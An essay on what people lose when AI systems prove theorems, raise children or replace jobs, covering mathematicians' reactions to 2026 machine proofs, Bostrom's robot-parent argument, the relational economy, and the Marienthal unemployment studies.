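Mathematicians want to know which statements are true, and most also want to understand why. When people proved hard theorems themselves, they usually came to understand them. In 2026 AI systems began proving major theorems before anyone understood the proofs, and mathematicians had to work out how much they cared about knowing a theorem was true and how much about understanding why.

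Mathematicians had little time to prepare. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the following July, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet, according to Howlett's *The summer AI ate math*.

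### Three results from autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes one that affected his family, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, seem too hard for computers to solve exactly at large scale, so programs look for approximate answers instead. The conjecture implies that for a family of these problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is also too hard. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

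Another result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n grids by the obvious method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many expected the true limit to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October. In November the company released a second proof that no method can do better, along with a version written for a computer to check. The proof shows that any method that beat 9/4 could be used to shrink certain networks to a size that another theorem rules out. For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes a trillion steps, the 2024 exponent gives about 3 billion, and 9/4 gives 1 billion.

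In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In the original hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read it.

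For now, the product of OpenAI's mathematical work is mostly knowledge. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of its October results, though he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. Maier likewise thinks the matrix theorem won't change practical computing.

### Knowing the answer and being first

Someone who has spent years on a conjecture may want to know whether it is true, be the first to prove it, understand the proof, and enjoy looking for it.

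A machine proof supplies the first of these, especially if a computer has checked it. Otherwise, people have to rely on experts reading the argument, and OpenAI withdrew three unchecked manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error. Researchers can use a checked theorem at once. For example, the running times of many algorithms depend on the matrix exponent, and Maier points out that those estimates would have a definite value if the exponent is exactly 9/4. Moshkovitz also gained something from knowing the answer. She had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but many of her colleagues had.

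But she can no longer be the first to prove it. Lederman compares discoveries to unexplored territory, which can be seen for the first time only once. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority".

Lederman once thought that discovery was valuable in itself, but he now thinks that only its consequences matter. His example is Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse. For Lederman, the consequences that matter are the discoverer's joy, the understanding gained and the problems solved.

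The example does show that being first matters little in itself. It is less reassuring about machine proofs, because the alien kept its penicillin to itself and Fleming's patients still needed him. OpenAI published its proofs, so a mathematician who found one of them again next year would be like someone who rediscovered penicillin when every pharmacy already stocked it. She would lose both priority and the chance to make a difference, and would keep only the joy and the understanding on Lederman's list.

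Mathematicians may also have cared too much about priority. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) calls one result his best theorem, although he never wrote it down. He had already left academia to found a start-up when he announced it in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk, hoping somebody would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

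The geometer William Thurston described something similar in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". Early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. Many interesting questions remained, but people had heard that he was answering them all. In later work he put more effort into explaining the background so that others could join in. If one mathematician could drive others out of a field, 372 results in a day might drive them out of several.

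### Understanding the proof

Thurston thought that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Bessis quotes him as saying, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In his 1994 essay, Thurston applied this to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a very long computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought this was because they wanted a proof that a person could understand, not because they doubted the theorem.

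The proofs of 2026 create the same dissatisfaction on a much larger scale. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how it could apply, and it relied on a new code (a scheme for encoding information) that she described as alien. She had to ask one of OpenAI's models to piece together basic claims scattered over many pages.

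People have begun to supply what such papers lack. Within weeks of the October result on matrices, Amir Shpilka (2026) explained it for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof and that three other mathematicians extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Those three also showed that this type of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4. Bessis worries that nobody will write up a theorem once somebody else has claimed it. That worry doesn't hold for a famous theorem, though it may still hold for most of the other 371.

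People therefore still have to understand a proof themselves after a machine finds it, and they may have more to understand than before. A machine can't understand the proof for Moshkovitz, just as it can't take her walk for her. But it could explain the proof to her, and better models may do this very well.

Mathematicians often quote Thurston in defence of human mathematics, but his view gives limited support to the idea that doing mathematics is valuable in itself. He treats the product of mathematics as a community of people who understand it, rather than as theorems. If only that product mattered, everyone should welcome a machine that proved every theorem and explained it perfectly. People may understand a proof properly only if they have struggled to find it, but that would make the struggle valuable as a means to understanding. A mathematician who thinks something would be lost even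 if everyone understood everything has to value the search itself.

### Enjoying the search

A mathematician could put OpenAI's paper aside and look for her own proof, and she might enjoy this as much as students enjoy a hard textbook exercise whose answer is already known. But few people would spend twenty years on an exercise. Until October, anyone working on the Unique Games Conjecture was also trying to find out whether it was true, and could hope to tell colleagues something nobody knew. Lee Sedol's complaint about players who take their moves from an answer key applies here too, but mathematicians also lose an audience waiting for the answer.

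Moshkovitz can still look for another proof, which she suspects exists, based on the half-space code, which she finds more natural. Her search would be more than a game in Suits's sense, because other researchers would probably learn more from a natural proof than from a bizarre one. But a machine might find that proof first too, and after that nobody else would need her to keep looking.

### Grief and welcome

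On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Aaronson wrote in a blog post, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and researchers in Berkeley that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist". They reacted angrily and interrupted him on every slide.

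Moshkovitz complained about the paper, but she also wrote that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out, and that there was a lot to learn from the aliens. The theorist Omer Reingold joked to Aaronson that he had said nothing when the machines came for the Navier–Stokes equations, because he had never worked on them, but realised things were serious when they came for a problem in his own field.

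The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release. People on social media especially mocked the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" in its statement. Aaronson replies that mathematical problems are open to anyone, and that the objection protects careers but the group has not shown how restraint would serve the public. He adds that nobody could enforce restraint anyway, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same abilities.

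Aaronson is right that mathematicians don't own their open problems. But the case for waiting is stronger here than it was for the cancer researcher. Delaying a cure lets patients die, while hardly anyone suffers if a conjecture stays open, and he sees no immediate use for the October results. The mathematicians could reasonably have asked OpenAI to release the results over several years, so that people had time to understand one batch before the next arrived. This would have slowed publication without requiring anyone to stop solving problems. Aaronson's last objection would still have applied, since someone else could have published the same theorems in the meantime.

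Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". He said mathematicians should begin by asking why they do mathematics at all. The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, whom Lederman quotes, had already predicted that "mechanization of our cognitive processes will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Mechanization has changed what counts as mathematics before. In the nineteenth century William Shanks calculated π by hand to 707 digits, though almost 200 digits at the end were wrong, and then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By the 1940s a machine could produce that table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand, and few mathematicians today would regard such a table as research.

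In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Princeton professor Mark Braverman says mathematicians should choose for themselves how their field changes next. They used to measure a result by how hard it was to prove, so they rarely had to ask what mathematics was for. Now they have to decide whether they most value understanding, the sport of solving problems, joy, teaching or applications. Critics may accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman says that doing so is their job. He argues that if alchemy became possible, nobody would blame an appraiser for lowering the price of gold the same day.

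The analogy holds for the prestige attached to proofs, which did depend on their scarcity. But Braverman also says that the significance of most theorems comes from the value people assign to them, which goes too far. In Tasioulas's example, Joe assigned great value to counting blades of grass, but that didn't make it worthwhile. Mathematicians can choose among insight, beauty and difficulty because each is a plausible reason to do mathematics whether or not they choose it.

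Braverman also argues that society will need many mathematically trained people to stay in charge of its machines, since nobody can govern a system whose outputs they must take on trust. He may well be right, but this makes mathematical skill valuable as a safeguard, which would give people a reason to study mathematics even if they disliked it.

### STOC asks authors to explain their papers

Committees have had to act before mathematicians agree on any of this. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules changed because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors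 who couldn't answer basic questions.

Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that people take responsibility for what they submit. Authors must also provide a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to appear on screen and allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

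The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665. The rules may have kept the number from rising further, but a limit of five papers per author could never do much by itself. Under that limit, 333 people writing alone could still submit 1,665 papers, and newcomers who each submit one are unaffected.

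The video is a better idea, and a manageable one. If each lasted 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. A video tests whether an author understands the result but not whether she found it, because someone could get a proof from a model, study it for two weeks and record an excellent talk. From Thurston's point of view that is fine, since one more person now understands the theorem and can explain it to others.

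### Hiring when anyone can produce a theorem

University departments could once treat a major theorem as evidence of talent, because few people could prove one. Daniel Lemire writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026) that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks.

Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reproduces two hiring guidelines that a group of theory faculty has proposed. Under these guidelines, committees would consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly than before how well the candidate understands those works, for example by having her explain them at a blackboard.

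A hypothetical example shows how asking applicants to explain their theorems can help a committee identify strong researchers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong researchers. Before AI, 80 of the strong applicants and 45 of the others have proved a major theorem. With AI, 90 of the strong applicants and 540 of the others have one. When the committee asks everyone with a theorem to explain it, 90% of the strong applicants in that group and 20% of the others give a good explanation.

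| Applicants who | Strong | Others | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| had a theorem before AI | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| have a theorem with AI | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| have a theorem and explain it well | 81 | 108 | 43% |

In this example, AI makes a theorem nearly worthless as evidence, and the test of understanding restores much of the evidence the committee lost. The test would be weaker if candidates rehearsed explanations a model had written.

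Fortnow, who used to chair a department, thinks the alternatives are worse. Authors will word their disclosures about AI carefully once committees judge them by those disclosures. Recommendation letters were always too kind, and many now seem to be written by AI. He also asks why it took AI to make his field put quality ahead of quantity. Sophie Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funding agencies already judge candidates on about three papers, because they had decided that counting publications was a bad way to assess research.

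The proposal's cutoff date suggests that its main purpose is to keep papers usable as a signal of ability. If its supporters had only wanted people to write fewer and better papers, they could have applied the limit to a candidate's whole career, as the European rules do. Instead, they limited only work produced since July 2026, when AI was already making theorems easy to obtain, and let committees count any number of older papers.

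If a perfect test revealed how able everyone was, hiring committees would have much less reason to question candidates about their papers, though they might still want colleagues who explain things well. STOC would still need speakers who understood their work, because people attend a conference to learn from one another. Its video rule therefore protects understanding as well as the signal of ability.

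In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks institutions to go further by immediately saying which mathematical activities they want to keep, then rewarding those activities with jobs, publications and prizes. This could let people make a career of explaining machine proofs. According to Bessis, mathematicians used to get little credit for this kind of work.

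Neither STOC nor the hiring proposal protects the human search for proofs. STOC lets authors use AI at every stage as long as they disclose it. Chess tournaments protect the search for moves by forbidding players to consult a program during a game. A conference could similarly accept only proofs that people found unaided, and some mathematicians might enjoy it very much. But its reviewers would have no reliable way to catch cheating, and anyone who needed one of the theorems could get it sooner from a machine.

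## A parent and a better robot carer

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks whether parents should go on raising their children once robots could do it better. Unlike most people who need a theorem proved, a child who wakes from a nightmare usually cares who helps.

### Purposes in a solved world

Bostrom supposes that AI development goes well and leads to what he calls a solved world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. People could still want things they lacked. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht, which they cannot both have. But neither could get it by working, because machines would do every job better and more cheaply.

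Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy", a problem that a good education for leisure could largely solve. "Deep redundancy" would affect leisure too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned their bodies overnight, or to study a language if a machine could write it into their brains.

Cuthbertson writes in *AI and the meaning of life* that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against this: pleasure, rich experiences such as contemplating beauty, activities worth doing for themselves, artificial purposes (goals like those in Suits's games), and ties to other people and their traditions. The ties to other people matter most for parents, because they can give someone a purpose that nobody invented just to have something to do.

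Suppose Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann herself to write the speech for his wedding. Ann then has a reason to write it herself, because handing the job to a machine would defeat her aim. Many traditions work the same way, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be continuing its traditions. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent needs no longer obscure them.

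Bostrom even suggests that Ben could adopt such a wish to give Ann a purpose, though he admits this sounds a bit hokey. But a girl who asks her father to read to her is not trying to give him a purpose. Parents therefore seem to have one of the safest purposes in a solved world, though Bostrom doubts that they could keep even this one.

### The argument for stepping aside

Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute" and that parents might be slightly harming their children whenever they "indulged in some DIY parenting". As Lederman retells the case, the robot would be better at teaching the child to read and would never lose patience, so a parent who sometimes snaps at the child but insists on doing the job anyway would simply be selfish.

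The argument has three premises:

1. The robot would do every task of parenting better than the parent.
2. A child is better off overall with whoever does the tasks better.
3. A loving parent always does what is best for the child.

One objection to the first premise is that children learn from their parents' failings, for instance by seeing an adult lose her temper and apologise, but a good enough designer could build such failings into the robot. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's robot nanny as "flawed in all the right ways". A more serious doubt is whether the robot would feel anything. If it did not, it could soothe the child without caring about her. Some future machines might be conscious, however, so it is better to grant the premise and test the rest of the argument.

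The second premise is the weakest, and Bostrom himself gives a reason to reject it. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship. That value would be lost even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the switch, because the child would be wrong about who was looking after her.

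His answer gives parents a reason to keep caring for a child they already have a relationship with, but it doesn't explain why anyone should start such a relationship. A baby raised by a robot from birth would have no earlier bond to lose, and might come to love the robot. To argue that parents should care for their newborns themselves, one would have to claim that love between parents and children is worth bringing about, not only worth keeping once it exists. Most people believe this, but it is a further claim about value, and one could hold it partly for the parents' sake.

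The third premise is stricter than the standard parents set for themselves. They move house for a job or go out for the evening when the child would rather they stayed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin argues that parents' wellbeing should count equally with their children's. His co-host, Luisa Rodriguez, who was pregnant at the time, found it strange to hear anyone say so aloud. If Wiblin is right, a parent may accept a slight harm to the child, but not a serious one, for something that matters a great deal to the parent.

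Wiblin had also run a Twitter poll on a present-day version of the case, asking whether it was good parenting to hire a "supernanny" whom the child would find more enriching and more fun to play with than the parent. As Rodriguez and Wiblin discuss, about half of the respondents called it good or acceptable and half called it bad or very bad. We can't infer what parents in general think from a poll of whoever happened to see it, but the split suggests that the answer isn't obvious.

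### An injection and a bedtime story

People may be divided because "care" can mean a service or part of a relationship. A service has a result that an observer could measure, such as a clean wound or a child who can read. When care is part of a relationship, who gives it is part of the care, so a different carer would be giving something else.

Suppose a diabetic girl needs insulin every evening. A good injection gives her the right dose with as little pain as possible. If a robot never makes a mistake and her father occasionally does, he should let the robot do it. He can hold her hand during the injection, which is what she wanted from him.

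Afterwards, he reads her a story. The robot could do the voices better and choose a book that exactly suited her vocabulary. But when her father reads, she also learns that he wants to spend the evening with her. She could not learn that from a robot, however well it read, and a robot disguised as her father could only deceive her about it.

A simple rule fits both cases. Let m be the quality of the machine's service, p the quality of the parent's, and r the worth of having the parent do it. The parent should do the task if

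r > m − p.

For the injection, m − p includes the risk of a dangerous overdose, which no amount of closeness would justify, whereas for the story it is only some worse acting.

Here r differs from the process value of baking or proving theorems because the child shares in it. When a machine proved the Unique Games Conjecture, other researchers got the theorem they wanted, and the loss was mainly Moshkovitz's. If a machine reads the story, both the girl and her father lose something. The machine has not supplied the same result for her, which answers the substitution question in her case.

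Lederman's reply to Bostrom works only if the right-hand side of the rule is small. He points out that at least some care work, unlike curing a deadly disease, meets small needs, and that the value people get from helping one another might well outweigh their doing it worse than a robot. This is convincing when a parent reads a child a single story, but small harms can add up. A parent who snapped at a child once a week for fifteen years would do so 780 times, and the child might remember it as what her parent was like. For Lederman's reply to hold, the harm has to stay small over a whole childhood.

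He adds that even if Bostrom were right, and parents no longer showed their love by changing nappies, they could still love their children. Wiblin's experience supports this. He has a good relationship with his parents, although they expected him to entertain himself when he was bored. A relationship seems to need a lot of time together but no particular chore, so parents could give up most of the chores without losing the relationship.

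It is less clear that parents could give up all of the care. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom wonders whether loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, though Hammerton notes that he doesn't systematically defend this idea against rival theories. A parent who only loved and appreciated the child, while the robot did everything, would have a role rather like that of a relative who lives abroad. Even active parents would need other purposes too, because, as Chace notes in a review of Bostrom's book, raising children could fill only a small part of the very long lives Bostrom imagines.

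### Paying for a person

If a child can care who reads the story, a customer may care who serves the coffee. Bostrom suggests that people might insist on a human for some jobs, such as priest, politician and prostitute. *What Will Remain for People to Do* calls such tastes "preference limits" to automation and distinguishes them from "moral limits", which apply to tasks that people ought not to leave to machines.

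In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects these preferences to support a large part of the economy, which he calls the "relational sector". It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. Imas draws on the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, he argues, people will again spend more on the things they want more of as they get richer, which will often be other people's attention.

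He cites several kinds of evidence. One economic study attributes over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to the value of one made by AI. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas.

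The evidence on incomes and spending shows that richer people buy more services, but not that they would refuse a machine that provided those services equally well. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors Imas has in mind, but many of them have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work. The experiment is more relevant because it varied how much of the work AI had done. However, it measured the appeal of owning something that other people cannot have, which is not why patients value a nurse.

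Philip Trammell, another economist, objects in a comment below the essay that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing, as a share of income, on human performers. The rich have always spent more on such things than the poor, but inventors kept creating new goods for everyone to buy instead, and advanced AI would presumably create them faster. This is a strong objection to any forecast based on what billionaires buy now. But Trammell does not think the outcome is settled. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he shows that even a mild preference for human services could keep labour's share of income high, because machines can multiply until another machine-made good adds very little, while there is never more than one worker per person.

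Imas claims only that the sector will remain substantial in rich countries, and he allows that labour's overall share of income may fall. If he is right, strangers would still need one another's work, as the pessimists about needed work wanted, but perhaps for a different reason. A baker whose customers want good bread can be proud of her skill, but if they mainly want bread from a human being, she also has to offer them her company. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, worries about an economy in which people succeed by being liked, though such an economy need not rank everyone on a single scale.

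### What happened when relationships were everything

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier accepts the prediction that relationships will become central, and she dreads that future. She looks for societies in which people already lived this way, beginning with eighteenth-century aristocrats, who were rich, did not work for pay, and gained land and offices through their connections.

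The duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles, described this life in his famous memoirs. He spent much of his time in legal disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could keep a ceremonial hat on in the presence of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Catherine the Great was far more curious and open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe the same kind of life in St Petersburg, where people had no privacy and nearly every conversation was about getting closer to power.

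Collier's second case is meant to show that a guaranteed income would not cure the problem, even though the courtiers depended on a monarch for their advancement. In the 1980s the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in a Midwestern city, only one of whom had a job. They had all the money they needed and spent much of their time raising funds for operas and hospitals. About a third disliked the work but thought it was their duty. One said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." They mixed with a narrow set of families and took care that their children married within it.

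Her third case is a working-class Italian American district of Boston, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. The residents had jobs but cared little about them, and spent their evenings with relatives and childhood friends. Their community was warm and close, but they also bullied boys who did too well at school, and distrusted leaders so much that they could not organise to stop the city from demolishing their homes.

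Collier concludes that when people's dignity comes from belonging to a group, they police its members and keep others out. Paid work gives them another source of respect, based on what they do rather than whom they know. She credits Adam Smith with seeing that this also improves friendship, since people who can earn their own living can choose friends because they like them, not because they need allies.

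Collier's cases show that a life built on relationships can be petty and confining, but not that it has to be. Each group also had something to fight over or defend, whether royal favour, inherited wealth or a precarious living. Collier grants that the courtiers' behaviour came from centuries of feudal custom and that a modern society would start from a better place. Imas's experiment makes her worry harder to dismiss. If people especially want what others cannot have, machines could make everyone rich without ending competition, including competition for human attention.

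Vol. 1 Brooklyn's *I Am Quite at My Leisure* (2026) points out that Jane Austen's characters have time to pine for one another because servants do their housework, and that the heroine of *Emma* might have had ten or fifteen servants. Robots could take over the washing. But if being waited on by a person became a luxury, the rich would want servants again, and anyone without another income would have to serve them.

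### Care that nobody chose

Calling care a relationship can also make it sound gentler than it is. Rodriguez says nausea in the first three months of her pregnancy meant she could not work as much and did not want to socialise, and she already expected to feel guilty for not playing with her child enough. Wiblin thinks parents now expect themselves to play with their children constantly, which would have puzzled people in the eighteenth century, though he says he checked this with language models. 80,000 Hours calls the ideal of a stay-at-home mother doing over 90% of the child-raising "a complete historical aberration".

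A mother who does nearly all the care work because nobody else will do it has not chosen it the way a golfer chooses to play with clubs and bunkers. Telling her that no machine could replace her may only make it harder for her to rest. Paid carers have not chosen their work in that way either. Imas lists nurses and childcare workers among those whose jobs will last, but he grants that they may still be selling their warmth to an employer. A worker who has to seem fond of customers to keep her job has less choice about showing affection than the father with the storybook.

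The objection counts against making people provide care, and it gives parents a good reason to want the robot in the house. The bedtime story is worth having partly because the father wants to be there, so the girl gets less from it if he is exhausted and resentful. The objection also shows that Bostrom's case is unfair in comparing a tireless robot with a parent who snaps. Parents often snap because they are tired. If the robot got up at four in the morning and did the laundry, the parent who read the story would be more patient, and the robot's advantage would be smaller.

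## Marienthal: unemployment in the 1930s and guaranteed jobs in the 2020s

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. By the end of 1931, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in paid work. Most of the people who lost their work had nothing to replace it with.

That winter, a research team including Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel came to study how unemployment was affecting the village. Ninety years later, the public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the same municipality, and economists measured the effects. Together, the two projects show that most of what people lose when they lose a job is its side benefits.

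### The village that stopped reading

The researchers opened a file on every family, asked people to write down how they spent each hour of a day, and collected menus, school essays and library records. They also secretly timed people walking down the main street.

Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although people had more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say afterwards what they had done all day. Women walked faster, because they still had households to run. The researchers called the men's free time a "tragic gift", a phrase that Quinz and Flecker (2023) take up in *Marienthal.reversed*, their own study of the village. Unemployment mostly made people give up, although the team had expected it to make them rebel.

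*Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), the book from the project, sorts 100 of the neediest families by attitude. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families kept their homes and children in order but expected nothing more. Desperate families also kept up their households, but without hope, and apathetic families had stopped looking after theirs.

| Attitude | Families | Monthly income per adult, in schillings |
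|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | 48 | 30 |
| Desperate | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | 25 | 19 |

Across the whole village, the researchers judged about seven in ten families to be resigned and fewer than one in ten to be desperate or apathetic.

Families' attitudes closely followed their incomes. The apathetic families had little more than half as much money as the unbroken ones, so they may have despaired because they were poor rather than because they were idle. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, point out that the team did not try to find a comparison group, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The fall in reading is harder to explain by poverty, since the books were free, though hungry and frightened people may find it hard to concentrate. Marienthal looks rather like the "nervous breakdown" that Keynes feared in 1930, but he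 was imagining people with plenty of money.

### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's reply

Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory. People take jobs to earn a living, which she called the manifest benefit of employment. But employment also gives them five latent benefits, which nobody designed it to provide:

- time structure, because work divides up the day and the week
- social contact beyond the family
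- status, and an identity that goes with it
- regular activity
- collective purpose, from sharing in aims that go beyond one's own

On this theory, people who lose a job lose all five at once, and would suffer even if the state replaced their wages. Most of these are side benefits of work. A choir can fill an evening, introduce people to one another and give them a shared aim. Collective purpose is harder to replace if a person wants to contribute to something others need, such as feeding the town.

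The psychologist David Fryer replied that Jahoda had underrated the manifest benefit. People want to direct their own lives, he argued, and someone with hardly any money cannot plan beyond the end of the week. In his view, the damage comes from poverty and the loss of control it causes. If the state gave unemployed people a secure and adequate income with no conditions, Fryer would expect most of the harm to disappear, while Jahoda would expect much of it to remain.

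In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review of research on people without paid work, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) describe a direct test of the two theories. Creed and Macintyre asked unemployed people in Australia about their finances, their access to each latent benefit and their psychological wellbeing. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best, as Fryer would expect. But status, time structure and collective purpose also helped to predict it, so neither theory was enough by itself. Social contact and regular activity did not add significantly to the prediction.

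Creed and Macintyre questioned people at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether unstructured days make people miserable or result from misery. Their result about social contact does fit other findings, however. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Europeans see their friends about as often as other people do, and sometimes more, and that they drop out of clubs and outings mainly because they can't afford them.

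### When a whole plant closes

People who are already ill or depressed may be more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones. Studying plant closures avoids this problem, because the employer dismisses everyone, healthy or not. Researchers can compare these workers with similar people whose workplaces stayed open.

Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen studied displaced workers in Denmark. Chan and colleagues report that the study found mortality among these workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% higher twenty years later. Job loss also raised the risk of suicide, and of death or hospital treatment for traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. These are relative increases, so if 2 in 1,000 such workers would normally die in a year, 79% more would mean between 3 and 4 in 1,000. That is still a great deal of harm, given Denmark's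 generous benefits.

The closures provide much better evidence of cause than the files from Marienthal, but they don't show which part of the job mattered. The Danish workers lost their wages, their routine, their standing and the work itself on the same day. Not all of them were out of work for twenty years, so some of the later deaths must reflect lasting damage rather than still having nothing to do. Researchers disagree about how common such damage is. A recent American study cast doubt on whether unemployment has lasting psychological effects, while a German study using the same methods found effects at least five years after people had gone back to work.

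Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people's average mood over a day was about the same as that of people with jobs, because the unemployed spent less time on work they disliked and more on leisure. But they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. They seem to have judged their lives by something other than how they felt from day to day.

### Retiring from unemployment

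Economists have explored what that standard might be by studying unemployed people who reach retirement age. The state then counts them as retired instead of unemployed, although they still have no job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans through this change in *Changing Identity* (2014). Long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied as before. Chan and colleagues note that this kind of improvement can happen without any change in income or routine.

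Retirement helped even though the days were just as empty, so empty days had not caused all the harm. The obvious explanation is that people expect a man of 60 to have a job, but not a man of 67. Retirement lets him meet their expectations without doing anything. In Jahoda's terms, he regains his status but none of the other four benefits.

Fryer could offer another explanation, that part of the improvement comes from regaining control. A retired person no longer has to apply for jobs, answer to an employment office or worry that it will cut off his benefits. A pension may be no larger than the benefit it replaces, but it is much more secure. On either explanation, the gain does not come from working.

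The result fits Scripter's worry that people who lose their jobs may see themselves as failures while society still expects everyone to work. Once nobody had to work, that expectation would end, and this part of the harm might largely disappear.

### A guaranteed job for everyone who wanted one

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began to guarantee jobs in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Residents qualified if they had been unemployed for at least nine months. They had to attend about eight weeks of training. After that they could refuse a job and keep their benefits, but Kasy and Lehner report that nobody refused an offer.

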